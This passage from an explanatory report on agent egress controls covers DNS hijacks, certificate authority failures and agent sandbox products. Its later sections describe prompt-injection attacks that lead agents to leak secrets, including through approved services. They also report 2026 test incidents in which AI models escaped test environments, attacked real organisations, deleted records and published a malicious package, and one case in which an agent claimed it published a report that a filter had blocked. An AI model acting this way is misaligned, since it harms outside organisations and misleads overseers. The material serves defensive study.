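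The 30-day gap is also useful for maintaining an allow list. So and colleagues recommend that anyone who depends on a domain monitor it, because it will stop working long before it changes hands. An agent's operator could look up every domain on the list each day and suspend any that have stopped working. This takes almost no effort, yet one agent product's allow list has included an expired domain.

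None of this helps with hijacked records or compromised sites, where the registered owner is the same as before.

### Monitoring DNS records

Organisations can prevent many hijacks by deleting DNS records they no longer need. They often don't, according to Shakhov, quoted in EdScoop, because these records never expire, nobody gets an alert when the service behind one disappears, and most university IT departments have no full inventory of their subdomains.

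Cloud companies could prevent hijacks even when their customers forget. Frieß and colleagues recommend that platforms refuse to reissue recently released names. All the hijacks they found were on services that let customers choose the name, and they found none on Google Cloud, which assigns names at random. They also suggest monitoring the public logs of new website certificates, which can alert an owner within hours if a hijacker obtains one. But only 18.2% of the hijacked names had valid certificates, so monitoring would probably miss most cases.

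Progress is slow partly because the parties disagree about who is responsible. Infoblox blames Sitting Ducks attacks on incorrect settings at the registrar and inadequate checks by DNS providers, and considers both problems solvable. DigitalOcean, one of the providers concerned, told Krebs on Security that the root cause was owners' poor management of their domains, though it was exploring ways to reduce the problem. TechTarget reports that security agencies also give mistakes like these less attention because they don't qualify for an entry in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

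An agent's operator can't fix other people's DNS records but can write narrower allow-list entries. An entry for every subdomain of cdc.gov would have admitted the pages that Krebs found, while an entry for only the CDC's main website would have excluded them. About 91% of the hijacked names that Frieß and colleagues found were subdomains, many presumably too obscure for anyone to put on an allow list by name. The other 9% were organisations' registered domains, for which even a narrow entry could have admitted the attacker.

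## Certificate authorities: when the trusted gatekeeper fails

The open web has too many sites for anyone to approve individually, so each browser or operating system comes with a list of certificate authorities, the organisations it trusts to certify who controls a domain name. The browser accepts a site's identity if any authority on the list has certified it. Someone who wants an agent to work on the open web could similarly delegate approval to a few trusted raters, and would then depend on them as browsers depend on authorities.

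### What a certificate proves

A web server that offers encrypted connections keeps a private key secret and shows visitors a matching public key. Its owner asks a certificate authority to sign a statement that the public key belongs to the server's domain name, and this signed statement is the certificate. Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that the visitor's software checks the signature against its own list of authorities to tell the real site from an impostor.

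Authorities usually sign in two steps. They use a root certificate, which is on the browser's list, to sign intermediate certificates, and use those to sign certificates for websites. Zeltser (2026), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, traces the web's use of this design to 1995 and identifies three assumptions behind it, none of which has held: authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently, software would stop accepting a certificate once its authority revoked it, and the list of roots would stay stable.

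By default, any authority on the list can vouch for any name, so a site's security depends on the weakest authority, even if the site's owner chose a better one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a list has 100 authorities and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of a failure that lets an attacker forge certificates. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Every gatekeeper added to such a list adds risk for every site, including those that never use it.

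An ordinary certificate is also no evidence of good conduct, because it shows only that somebody controlled a domain name when the authority checked. Phishers control their own domains, so they can get certificates too. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's detector drew the sites it checked from newly issued certificates, so all of the roughly 25,000 phishing sites it found had one.

Reputation scores still need certificates. Without them, an attacker who could intercept an agent's traffic could pose as a well-rated domain and benefit from its score.

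### DigiNotar's forged certificates

Attackers impersonated Google in this way in 2011, using certificates forged at the Dutch authority DigiNotar. *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011) summarises the findings of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT. The break-in seems to have happened on 17 June. DigiNotar noticed it two days later but apparently did nothing, although its parent company dated the discovery to 19 July.

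The first known false certificate dates from 10 July, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. Investigators eventually listed 531 false certificates, for names that included Google, Facebook, Skype and Microsoft, and De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* describes that list as incomplete. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites reports that attackers used the certificates for two months to eavesdrop on people in Iran. Up to 300,000 Iranian users may have been affected, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*.

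Those users' browsers would have shown the correct domain name. A reputation score for google.com would have been excellent, and an egress control that relied on it would have approved every intercepted connection.

DigiNotar said nothing in public until Google's users encountered the attacks. By then nobody could identify all the false certificates, so browser makers blocked every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government, whose digital ID system depended on DigiNotar's certificates, took control of the company, which later went bankrupt, and warned residents that they could no longer trust the system.

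### Distrust without a known attack

Browser makers have since removed several authorities for poor practice, without waiting for an attack. The largest was Symantec. Google's investigation began with 127 improperly issued certificates, and the count reached 30,000 as Google asked more questions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. Google also complained that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, according to gHacks' *Google*, an article on the removal timeline. CircleID (2017) reports that Symantec strongly objected to Google's response.

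In March 2017, Google first proposed accepting Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods, from 33 months in Chrome 59 down to nine months in Chrome 64, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). After months of debate, it decided to remove them completely, in stages. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) allowed "reasonable time for a transition" to new systems that independent companies would run. In the spring of 2018, Chrome 66 stopped accepting certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 ended support for the old systems that October.

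The delay occurred because so many sites depended on Symantec. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites would break in Chrome and other major browsers if their operators didn't replace the certificates in time. Symantec also sold certificates under the names VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, so some operators may not have known they were affected. About 19 months passed between the first proposal and Chrome 70, and during that time people kept relying on an authority that Google had already judged unreliable.

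The next large removal was simpler. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, and Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set the start date at 12 November. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020. Entrust replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misinterpreted the industry's rules and that its attempt to fix this had caused further errors unrelated to security.

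An authority's response to a minor error is some of the best available evidence of how it would handle a serious one, so Entrust's response matters even if it is right that its errors endangered nobody. Google used similar reasoning in 2025 when it removed Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. The Stack reports that Google cited "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. In effect, Google scored the authorities' reputations on their past conduct.

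Chrome rejected only the certificates that these two authorities issued after 31 July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*. Google pointed out that site operators could delay the effect by getting a new certificate from either company before the deadline. A dated cutoff suits a careless authority, whose existing certificates are probably mostly correct. It would have done little about DigiNotar, because its false certificates already existed.

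### How public logs expose false certificates

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks partly because no public record of issued certificates existed. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, now provides one. Jxck describes how it works:

1. An authority submits each certificate to a public log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed and dated receipt.
3. The website presents the receipt along with the certificate, and browsers reject a certificate that has none.
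4. The owner of a domain name monitors the logs and asks for the revocation of any certificate it did not request.

An attacker with a forged certificate must therefore either publish it in the logs, where the victim can see it, or have browsers reject it. The logs don't prevent forgery, and a published false certificate works until somebody notices it and browser makers block it.

Discovering that a certificate authority has failed can take a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that address for a public DNS service. An attacker who impersonated the service could have sent its users to the wrong addresses, though this would have required more than a certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports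 no evidence that this happened. Fina said it had been testing its own issuing process, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

Cloudflare learned of the certificates from outsiders, about a year and a half after the first was issued. It said that it managed too many names to review new certificates by hand, and that it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they produced too much noise. If a company with Cloudflare's expertise can't keep up with the certificate logs, many smaller companies probably don't monitor them at all.

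Chrome, Firefox and Safari users were safe because those browsers had never trusted Fina. Microsoft had, which left Windows and Edge users exposed, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates at the time, so Microsoft's users were taking on the full risk of another certificate authority for access to the sites those certificates covered.

### Weak keys at eMudhra

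A more dangerous failure came to light in October 2026. The Indian authority eMudhra had generated the private keys for eight intermediate certificates so badly that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. The weakness had existed since April 2025. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), anyone could impersonate any website to software that still trusted those intermediates. This failure also matters more for agents, because the programs they use had the least protection.

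Browser makers reacted quickly. In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson told Mozilla's security forum that Mozilla received a researcher's report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to install anything. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public incident notice. The public logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates. The main browsers reject unlogged certificates, so their users could not have been attacked even before the block.

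Most other software lacks these protections. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains that by default curl, Python, Node, Java, git and similar tools trust the authorities listed in a file on the machine. They check neither the public logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Agents that write and run code rely on these tools, often to download and install more software. An attacker who could intercept the traffic could have used a forged certificate to replace that software with malicious code.

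Nobody knows whether this happened. According to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), eMudhra says that no website certificates were issued from the affected intermediates. This is only weak reassurance, because the company can check only its own records, and anyone who had worked out the keys could have signed certificates without leaving a trace there.

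The same article reports that eMudhra revoked the intermediates within 14 hours, but this did not protect tools that never check for revocation, which needed new files. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quotes an Apple notice that several command-line tools on Macs, including curl and Python, would ignore Apple's block until a later system update. Tsai also quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who expects a very long clean-up because so many forgotten machines and software containers carry old copies of the list. Operators often run agents in such containers, and a container built before October 2026 could keep trusting eMudhra's weak keys for as long as its operator reuses it.

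Software that couldn't block individual intermediates could only remove eMudhra's root certificate, which also blocked the legitimate sites that depended on it. Mozilla removed the root from the list it shares with other software, and Jackson acknowledged that users of that software would lose access to some servers. According to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing. People reported to Mozilla that two Indian government sites would not load, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident record links those reports to the case. Indian government sources called the effect on the country's sites limited and temporary in IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026).

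eMudhra decided within a week to leave the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. It still had a second root in Chrome, and Google was not satisfied with its answers about how it handled keys. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates under that root if their earliest log receipt was dated after 16 November 2026. Older ones would keep working. Using the receipt's date prevents an authority from getting around the cutoff by writing an earlier date on a new certificate.

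### Revocation, lifetimes and limits on issuers

Revocation should be the normal remedy for a bad certificate, but browsers long treated it as advisory, as Zeltser notes. If a browser couldn't find out whether a certificate had been revoked, it usually connected anyway. An attacker who can intercept a connection can often block that check too, so the protection tended to fail when someone needed it. Browser makers now send their own blocklists to users. Jackson says software needs no other fix for eMudhra's certificates if it reliably checks for revocation and refuses the connection when it gets no answer. Under that stricter rule, however, an outage at the revocation service can cut off legitimate sites, much as a failed blocklist can stop legitimate mail.

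Shorter lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted in April 2025 to lower the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate in steps:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

This helps when a thief steals one website's key, or when a domain changes hands and the old owner still has a certificate. It doesn't help much against a stolen or guessable intermediate key, because the attacker can sign a new certificate whenever the last one expires.

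Domain owners can also publish a DNS record called a CAA record, which names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain. *CVE-2026-14440*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the CAA records that Cloudflare manages automatically for customers as permissive by design. A bigger limitation is that authorities check the record but browsers don't. The record can stop an honest authority from issuing a certificate by mistake, but an intruder at DigiNotar or someone with eMudhra's keys could have ignored it.

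### How good the record is

Known failures are few compared with the number of certificates. Unmitigated Risk put Fina's 201 certificates at less than 0.00002% of the total, which implies at least a billion certificates. Even Symantec's 30,000, issued over several years, would be 0.003% of a billion.

That percentage is reassuring about clerical mistakes but much less so about attacks. DigiNotar's 531 known false certificates may have exposed 300,000 people, and anyone holding eMudhra's keys could have issued any number of false certificates. The count of failures is also a minimum, because before public logs existed, a forged certificate became known only if somebody happened to catch it in use. This is still true of forgeries aimed at software that doesn't check the logs.

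The logs have made a real difference, though. Nobody could compile a full list of DigiNotar's false certificates in 2011, but investigators in 2026 could rule out attacks on the main browsers within days. The system now seems to protect people with up-to-date browsers well, but an agent that fetches pages with a Python script has protection closer to what a browser user had in 2011.

### What a list for agents would need to copy

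The rule most worth copying is that an approval counts only if it is published. If raters had to log every approval publicly, and egress controls blocked any service without a signed receipt showing its approval was logged, a corrupt or hacked rater could not secretly approve a hostile site for a single victim.

But certificate logs work because a domain's owner knows which certificates it requested. Nobody is in quite the same position to check ratings of a service's conduct. A service has good reason to complain if its score is unfairly low, but a hostile service won't report that its score is too high. A public log of ratings would therefore probably expose unfair blocks sooner than dangerous approvals, unless somebody had a strong reason to look for those approvals.

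Emergency blocks also have to reach every program the agent uses. The eMudhra case suggests checking certificates in the egress control, because individual tools don't do so reliably. If the control handles the encrypted connection itself, it can require log receipts and apply browser makers' blocks on behalf of curl or Python. But it can then also read everything the agent sends, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

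An egress control can also trust far fewer authorities than a browser does. Browsers have to work for everyone, but Imam's invoice agent contacts only two destinations. If its operator accepted only the two authorities those sites use, the hypothetical 39% yearly chance of a dangerous failure would fall to about 1%. The operator would have to update the setting if either site switched authorities.

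For an agent with a wider range of contacts, the operator could require approval from two raters instead of one. If each wrongly approves 1% of hostile services, and their errors are independent, only 0.01% would get both approvals. Real raters might share data or be fooled by the same cloaked page, which would make the improvement smaller. The agent would also lose access to every service that only one rater had examined.

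### When a gatekeeper is too widely used to remove

Six issuers accounted for 98.7% of certificates, according to Unmitigated Risk. The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt had 46.5%, followed by DigiCert with 22.2% and Sectigo with 11.9%. If browser makers dropped the largest issuer overnight, nearly half of all certificates would stop working. Browser makers could remove an eMudhra root within days because relatively few sites depended on it, but they gave Symantec's customers more than a year to replace their certificates.

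The threat to remove a large authority is therefore less credible than the threat to remove a small one, and its managers presumably know this. Symantec's removal shows that browser makers can remove a large authority if they are patient, but the slow pace was tolerable because nobody was known to be exploiting Symantec's errors. If criminals had a large authority's keys, browser makers would have to choose between breaking a big part of the web and leaving everyone exposed.

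In the eMudhra incident, Helme reports, Sectigo had also vouched for all eight of the weak intermediates, using one of its own roots. Software that could only accept or reject whole roots would have had to drop that root too, which would have harmed Sectigo's unrelated customers. Browsers avoided this by blocking only the eight intermediates. A list for agents would similarly need a way to cancel some of a rater's approvals without discarding the rest.

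Sites can replace a certificate authority easily because one authority's certificate does the same job as another's. After Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Entrust's new certificates, Entrust continued by working with another authority, SSL.com, and Cloudflare added support for SSL.com to help Entrust's customers. Reputation scores are much harder to swap. The three threat lists that Plonka and colleagues tested had almost no matches in common, so changing raters in an emergency could cut an agent off from sites it needs and give it access to hostile ones. Running a second rater in the background beforehand, without letting it block anything, would reveal most of these differences.

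Approvals that expire quickly would also make it easier to remove a gatekeeper. If browsers or agents stop accepting its new approvals after a set date, its old ones all expire within one maximum lifetime. For website certificates, that maximum was 398 days under the old limit and will be 47 days from 2029. If agents relied on approvals that lasted a week, a failed rater's approvals would all expire within a week of the cutoff. But other raters would have only that week to examine every service it had approved, and they probably couldn't finish in time if it had been as dominant as Let's Encrypt.

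## Allow lists in today's agent products

Companies that sell agents restrict an agent's connections with fixed allow lists, which the customer or the maker writes. They have mostly avoided relying on outside raters, and none of their documented rules uses a reputation score.

### Five products and their defaults

Microsoft's preview for agents hosted on its Foundry service leaves the choice to the customer. Imam's example lists two exact host names and sets the default action to "deny". In Audit mode the customer can only observe the agent's calls, and the rules start blocking when the customer switches to Enforced mode. Microsoft separately allows the connections that Foundry itself needs, so a default of "deny" doesn't block every outbound connection.

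NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the machine and the network. The operator lists the destinations that may be reached. The rules in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* also name the programs that may use each destination, so Python's package installer can reach the site that hosts Python packages while other programs in the sandbox can't. If the agent tries an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator whether to allow it. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, an approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so one hasty approval can leave a destination open for a long time.

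Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for the shell commands it runs, but users have to turn it on. The sandbox's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, the user decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the domains together with the command instead. Administrators can lock the list so that the sandbox blocks every other domain. The list doesn't apply to Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages, which has separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

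OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no internet access by default when it works in OpenAI's cloud, although the scripts that set up its environment can go online. A user who turns access on can allow all domains, write an allow list or start from a preset one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the preset's roughly 70 domains, which programmers often need for downloading software. Codex also has no network access on a user's own computer until the user enables it. GitHub puts the cloud version of its Copilot agent behind a firewall by default, with a recommended allow list.

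| Product | Unlisted destinations | Who writes the list | What a rule can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry (preview) | Refused if the customer chooses and enforces that default | Customer | Host name |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Refused unless the operator approves | Operator | Host, port and program; optionally method, path and query |
| Claude Code's sandbox | No limit until the user turns the sandbox on; then the user or a model decides, unless the list is locked | User or administrator | Host name and port |
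| Codex in the cloud | All access off; refused if the user turns on a limited list | User, or OpenAI's preset | Domain; optionally method |
| Copilot cloud agent | Limited by a firewall | GitHub's recommended list, which customers can change | Domain or web address |

Another company, Aviatrix, offers the closest thing to a reputation score in its firewall for Foundry agents. The firewall applies a deny rule based on threat intelligence before its other rules, and refuses any destination not on the allow list. The threat feed can therefore only affect approved destinations. It might catch an approved site that somebody has broken into, or wrongly block one such as GitHub, whose addresses some feeds have listed as threats.

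### What the filter can see

Most of these filters allow or block a connection based on the destination's name. When a program opens an encrypted connection through the filter, it sends the name of the destination host, and the filter normally cannot read anything after that. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could give an approved name and reach a different host. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents. The system's filter also compares the approved name with the one in the encrypted connection's opening message, and rejects the connection if they differ.

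OpenShell can decrypt traffic to web services, which lets an operator write rules about a request's method (whether it reads or sends data), path (which part of the site it's for) and query (the details at the end of the address). For example, an operator could let a program download files from one folder of a site but not upload anything to it. If the operator doesn't specify the type of service, OpenShell checks only the host, port and program, and passes the data through without inspecting it.

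Even after an operator writes such detailed rules, OpenShell by default only logs violations and forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting this way because an untested rule can break the agent's work, and advises operators to switch to blocking after checking the logs. If an operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will log a leak without stopping it.

OpenAI offers a simpler version of the same idea, letting users limit Codex to the three request methods that normally only read information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to read a page can still carry private data in its address, as OpenAI explains in its warning about links.

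### Reaching a service and using it

Approving a domain by name approves everything that anyone can do there. OpenAI's preset list includes GitHub and the package site npm, which both let anyone with a free account publish. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from the security company PromptArmor, warns that a misled agent could put private data on an approved site where an attacker can read it. Broad entries for cloud providers are worse because they also cover servers that other customers rent. PromptArmor recommends approving the exact address the agent needs instead of the provider's whole domain.

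Among the makers of these products, NVIDIA calls each allowed destination a potential route for leaking data, and Anthropic says the same of any approach that permits outgoing traffic. The same problem with shared platforms makes domain scores uninformative about single pages, but here the agent is sending data as well as reading it.

An approved service may also contact other services for the agent. *Who Grades the Agent?* gives the example of the company that runs the agent's language model, which almost every agent connects to. That company may also offer file storage and web search. If the agent can use those, it can leave files for a later run or search the web, and the search traffic never passes through the agent's own filter. The test system therefore forwards only model requests by default. It also adds the access key itself, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

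Claude Code has a similar option for other credentials. Commands receive only a placeholder, and the filter substitutes the real credential in requests to hosts the user has named, so a hostile site not on that list would get only the placeholder. This protects the credential but not the agent's other data, and it requires the filter to decrypt traffic, which Anthropic still describes as experimental.

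### Three flaws behind approved names

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, came from an approved domain that Salesforce no longer owned. Agentforce agents handle customer records and read enquiries that strangers submit through a company's website. The security company Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), found that instructions hidden in an enquiry could make an agent leak sensitive data. A list of approved sites should have limited where the data could go. But one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it, according to Noma's account in Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Approving a domain by name assumes that its owner hasn't changed, which is the mistake behind residual trust.

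Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and it became public on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. In between, Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. Recovering the domain mattered at least as much as the stricter enforcement, because even a perfectly enforced list doesn't stop an attacker who can buy a domain on it.

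The repair also gave customers a list to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must add the outside domains their agents use, and that each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system. An administrator who approves a domain for some other purpose therefore approves it for the agents too. In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had announced another protection against prompt injection, which requires a person to confirm certain actions, such as canceling an order or resetting a password, before an agent takes them. This restricts what an agent does at a service it is already allowed to use.

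EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Microsoft fixed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, could leak private data through a trusted service that Microsoft itself ran, without an expired domain. The mistake was to assume that data sent to a trusted company's service would stay there. A reputation score would have failed in the same way, because the service really did belong to Microsoft and its good record was genuine.

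Until version 2.1.284, the filter in Claude Code's sandbox connected to whatever IP address an approved domain name resolved to, even one belonging to the user's own machine. The owner of a domain chooses that address and can change it at any time, so approving an outside website could in principle have given a command access to a private service on the machine. The filter now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, unless the user has also approved the address. Anthropic documents this as a change in behaviour and doesn't mention any attack. OpenShell has a similar check.

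### What allow lists stop

The strongest argument for allow lists is that they block new hostile services immediately, while deny lists block them only after they have been listed. Rotating addresses or buying domains in bulk doesn't help an attacker whose domains were never on the allow list. An agent with one narrow task, such as the invoice agent, loses almost nothing from the restriction.

An outside control is also valuable because models can be easy to mislead. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a small open-weight model contacted the attacker's server in about 88% of runs when it read web pages with hidden instructions, but never in 120 runs with ordinary pages. Larger models resist crude attacks better, but *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that wording still mattered a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, never leaked a test secret when pages asked for it in an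 obvious way, but leaked it in 40% of trials when pages presented it as a routine part of the task.

Some of those pages used a destination whose name resembled the trusted one, and GPT-4o sent the secret there in 40% of trials with one such name and 70% with another. An allow list rejects a name that only resembles a trusted one, because it compares the whole name.

Rahman and Kim report that an allow list reduces successful attacks to 0%, but this follows from their test setup. The agent had only one trusted destination, and sending the secret there didn't count as a leak, so a list containing only that destination couldn't fail. The result is useful for showing what a closed list guarantees, but it doesn't measure leaks through approved services.

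Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested that case in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. They gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which required it to send a report to an approved service, and planted instructions to leak a secret or change protected files. Two local servers, one standing in for the approved service and the other for an unapproved one, recorded what the agent sent them. The table shows their larger set of runs.

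| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on destinations and files | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Rules and sandbox, with approved requests delivered | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for known secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox without a network prevented all the harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. Delivering requests to approved destinations let those tasks succeed, but secrets leaked again because the rule checked where a request was going but not what it contained. Singh and Srinivasa summarise this as "destination authorization is not payload authorization".

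Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what a destination list achieves alone. Across the larger set and a smaller pilot, the agent leaked the secret 11 times without any controls, five times to the unapproved service and six times through the approved one. With the rules in place, the agent still leaked it six times. The rules seem to have stopped every leak to the unapproved service and none through the approved one, without causing any of the 32 ordinary runs to fail.

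The reduction from 11 to six depends on where the planted instructions sent the data. An attacker who knew the list would send data only to approved services, and a destination rule would then stop none of the leaks. The study used one local model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so the exact rates don't predict much about other agents, but a rule that checks only destinations would miss leaks to approved services in any agent.

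Checking the content helps but is hard to do well. The check for known secrets in the last row of the table looked for complete lines from a sensitive file, so it missed two leaks that contained only part of a line. Rahman and Kim found a similar weakness in a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret. The filter failed every time against an encoding it wasn't built to recognise.

Singh and Srinivasa had more success when they specified the permitted message instead of the forbidden secret. Their first version accepted only a few exact texts. It blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate reports, because the agent had written the line break differently. A version that tolerated such differences blocked both attacks and delivered both reports. The test used only four runs and one fixed message, so it shows that the approach can work but not how reliably, and few agents send messages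 that predictable.

The first version refused four times, and each time the agent said it had published the report. An operator who relied on the agent's account would not have known that the filter had blocked anything.

### What allow lists cost

Coding agents are a good test of how much allow lists hinder agents, since they need many sites but mostly the same ones. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 89 programming tasks, with and without the kinds of restrictions that companies impose. The strictest setup limited connections to 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. It also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrative privileges.

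Every agent did worse under all these restrictions together. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Much of the loss probably came from removing administrative privileges rather than from the allow list. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest rules, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only administrative privileges. Adding the allow list, read-only files and tighter limits on privileges lowered it only slightly more, to 65.1%.

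The tasks' standard solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which weren't on the allow list. But the network restriction alone made only one task impossible, because for the others an agent could get the same software or an equivalent from an approved site. Finding a substitute still takes time and money. About a quarter of the examined runs under the strictest rules had at least one blocked connection. Those runs averaged more than ten blocked connections each, so the agents often kept trying.

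Davidovich and colleagues measured how much work was lost under the restrictions, but they didn't measure security. A list of 205 domains that includes large public platforms leaves an attacker many approved places to send data, so the small loss of work doesn't show that a list can be safe without blocking much work.

An allow list can block far more legitimate work when it can't distinguish a dangerous action from an authorised one. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested a fixed list of permitted operations, rather than destinations, on agents that manage computer networks. About 5% of attacks still succeeded, much the same as when the agents were only instructed to be careful. The list also blocked all 30 attempts to make legitimate high-impact changes. A control that compared each request with a record of what had been approved let the valid changes through and blocked the ones that didn't match.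 For destinations, the equivalent would be to approve a site for one task and withdraw the approval afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode already does something similar. When its reviewing model approves domains for a command, only that command can access them, and only while it runs.

### Agents that need the open web

None of these tests involved open-ended research, where an allow list should hinder an agent most. Software is often available from several approved sites, but a local court's ruling or a small company's price list may exist on only one site, which nobody thought to approve. If an allow list covers 95% of the sites a research agent needs and the gaps fall at random, only about 36% of tasks that each need 20 sites will avoid a refusal.

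OpenShell and Claude Code can ask a person whether to allow an unlisted site. That works for a coding agent that occasionally needs a new package site, but a research agent would ask many more questions, and the answer would almost always be yes. If one new site in 1,000 is hostile and the agent asks about 50 a day, its user will be asked about a hostile site roughly every 20 days and will have little idea which one it was. Having a model answer instead avoids tiring the user, but the model then has to judge unfamiliar sites, and a site's name may reveal little about whether it is safe.

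Reputation scores could help here by identifying the few sites that a person should review. They would have the same weaknesses as domain scoring, especially with new domains and compromised sites, so they would suit requests that can't do much damage if the score is wrong.

Developers can separate an agent's reading from its acting. Rahman and Kim tested an arrangement in which the part of the agent that reads outside pages has no access to secret information. No attack succeeded, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness. In a product, the reading part could browse widely under a reputation filter, while the part that holds credentials could contact only services on a short allow list. A hostile page could still supply false information, and the listed services would still have no protection from the agent.

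## Agents that harmed reputable services: the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The organisations had done nothing wrong, so these incidents are a good way to judge whether scoring a destination's reputation can prevent this kind of harm.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems in six of those runs (about one in 23,500), which made up three incidents.

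The review missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access, including one from January that involved a break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

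All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's machine. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real one, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
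- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
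- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. The harm could easily have been worse if ordinary users had installed it.

### A test with deliberate internet access

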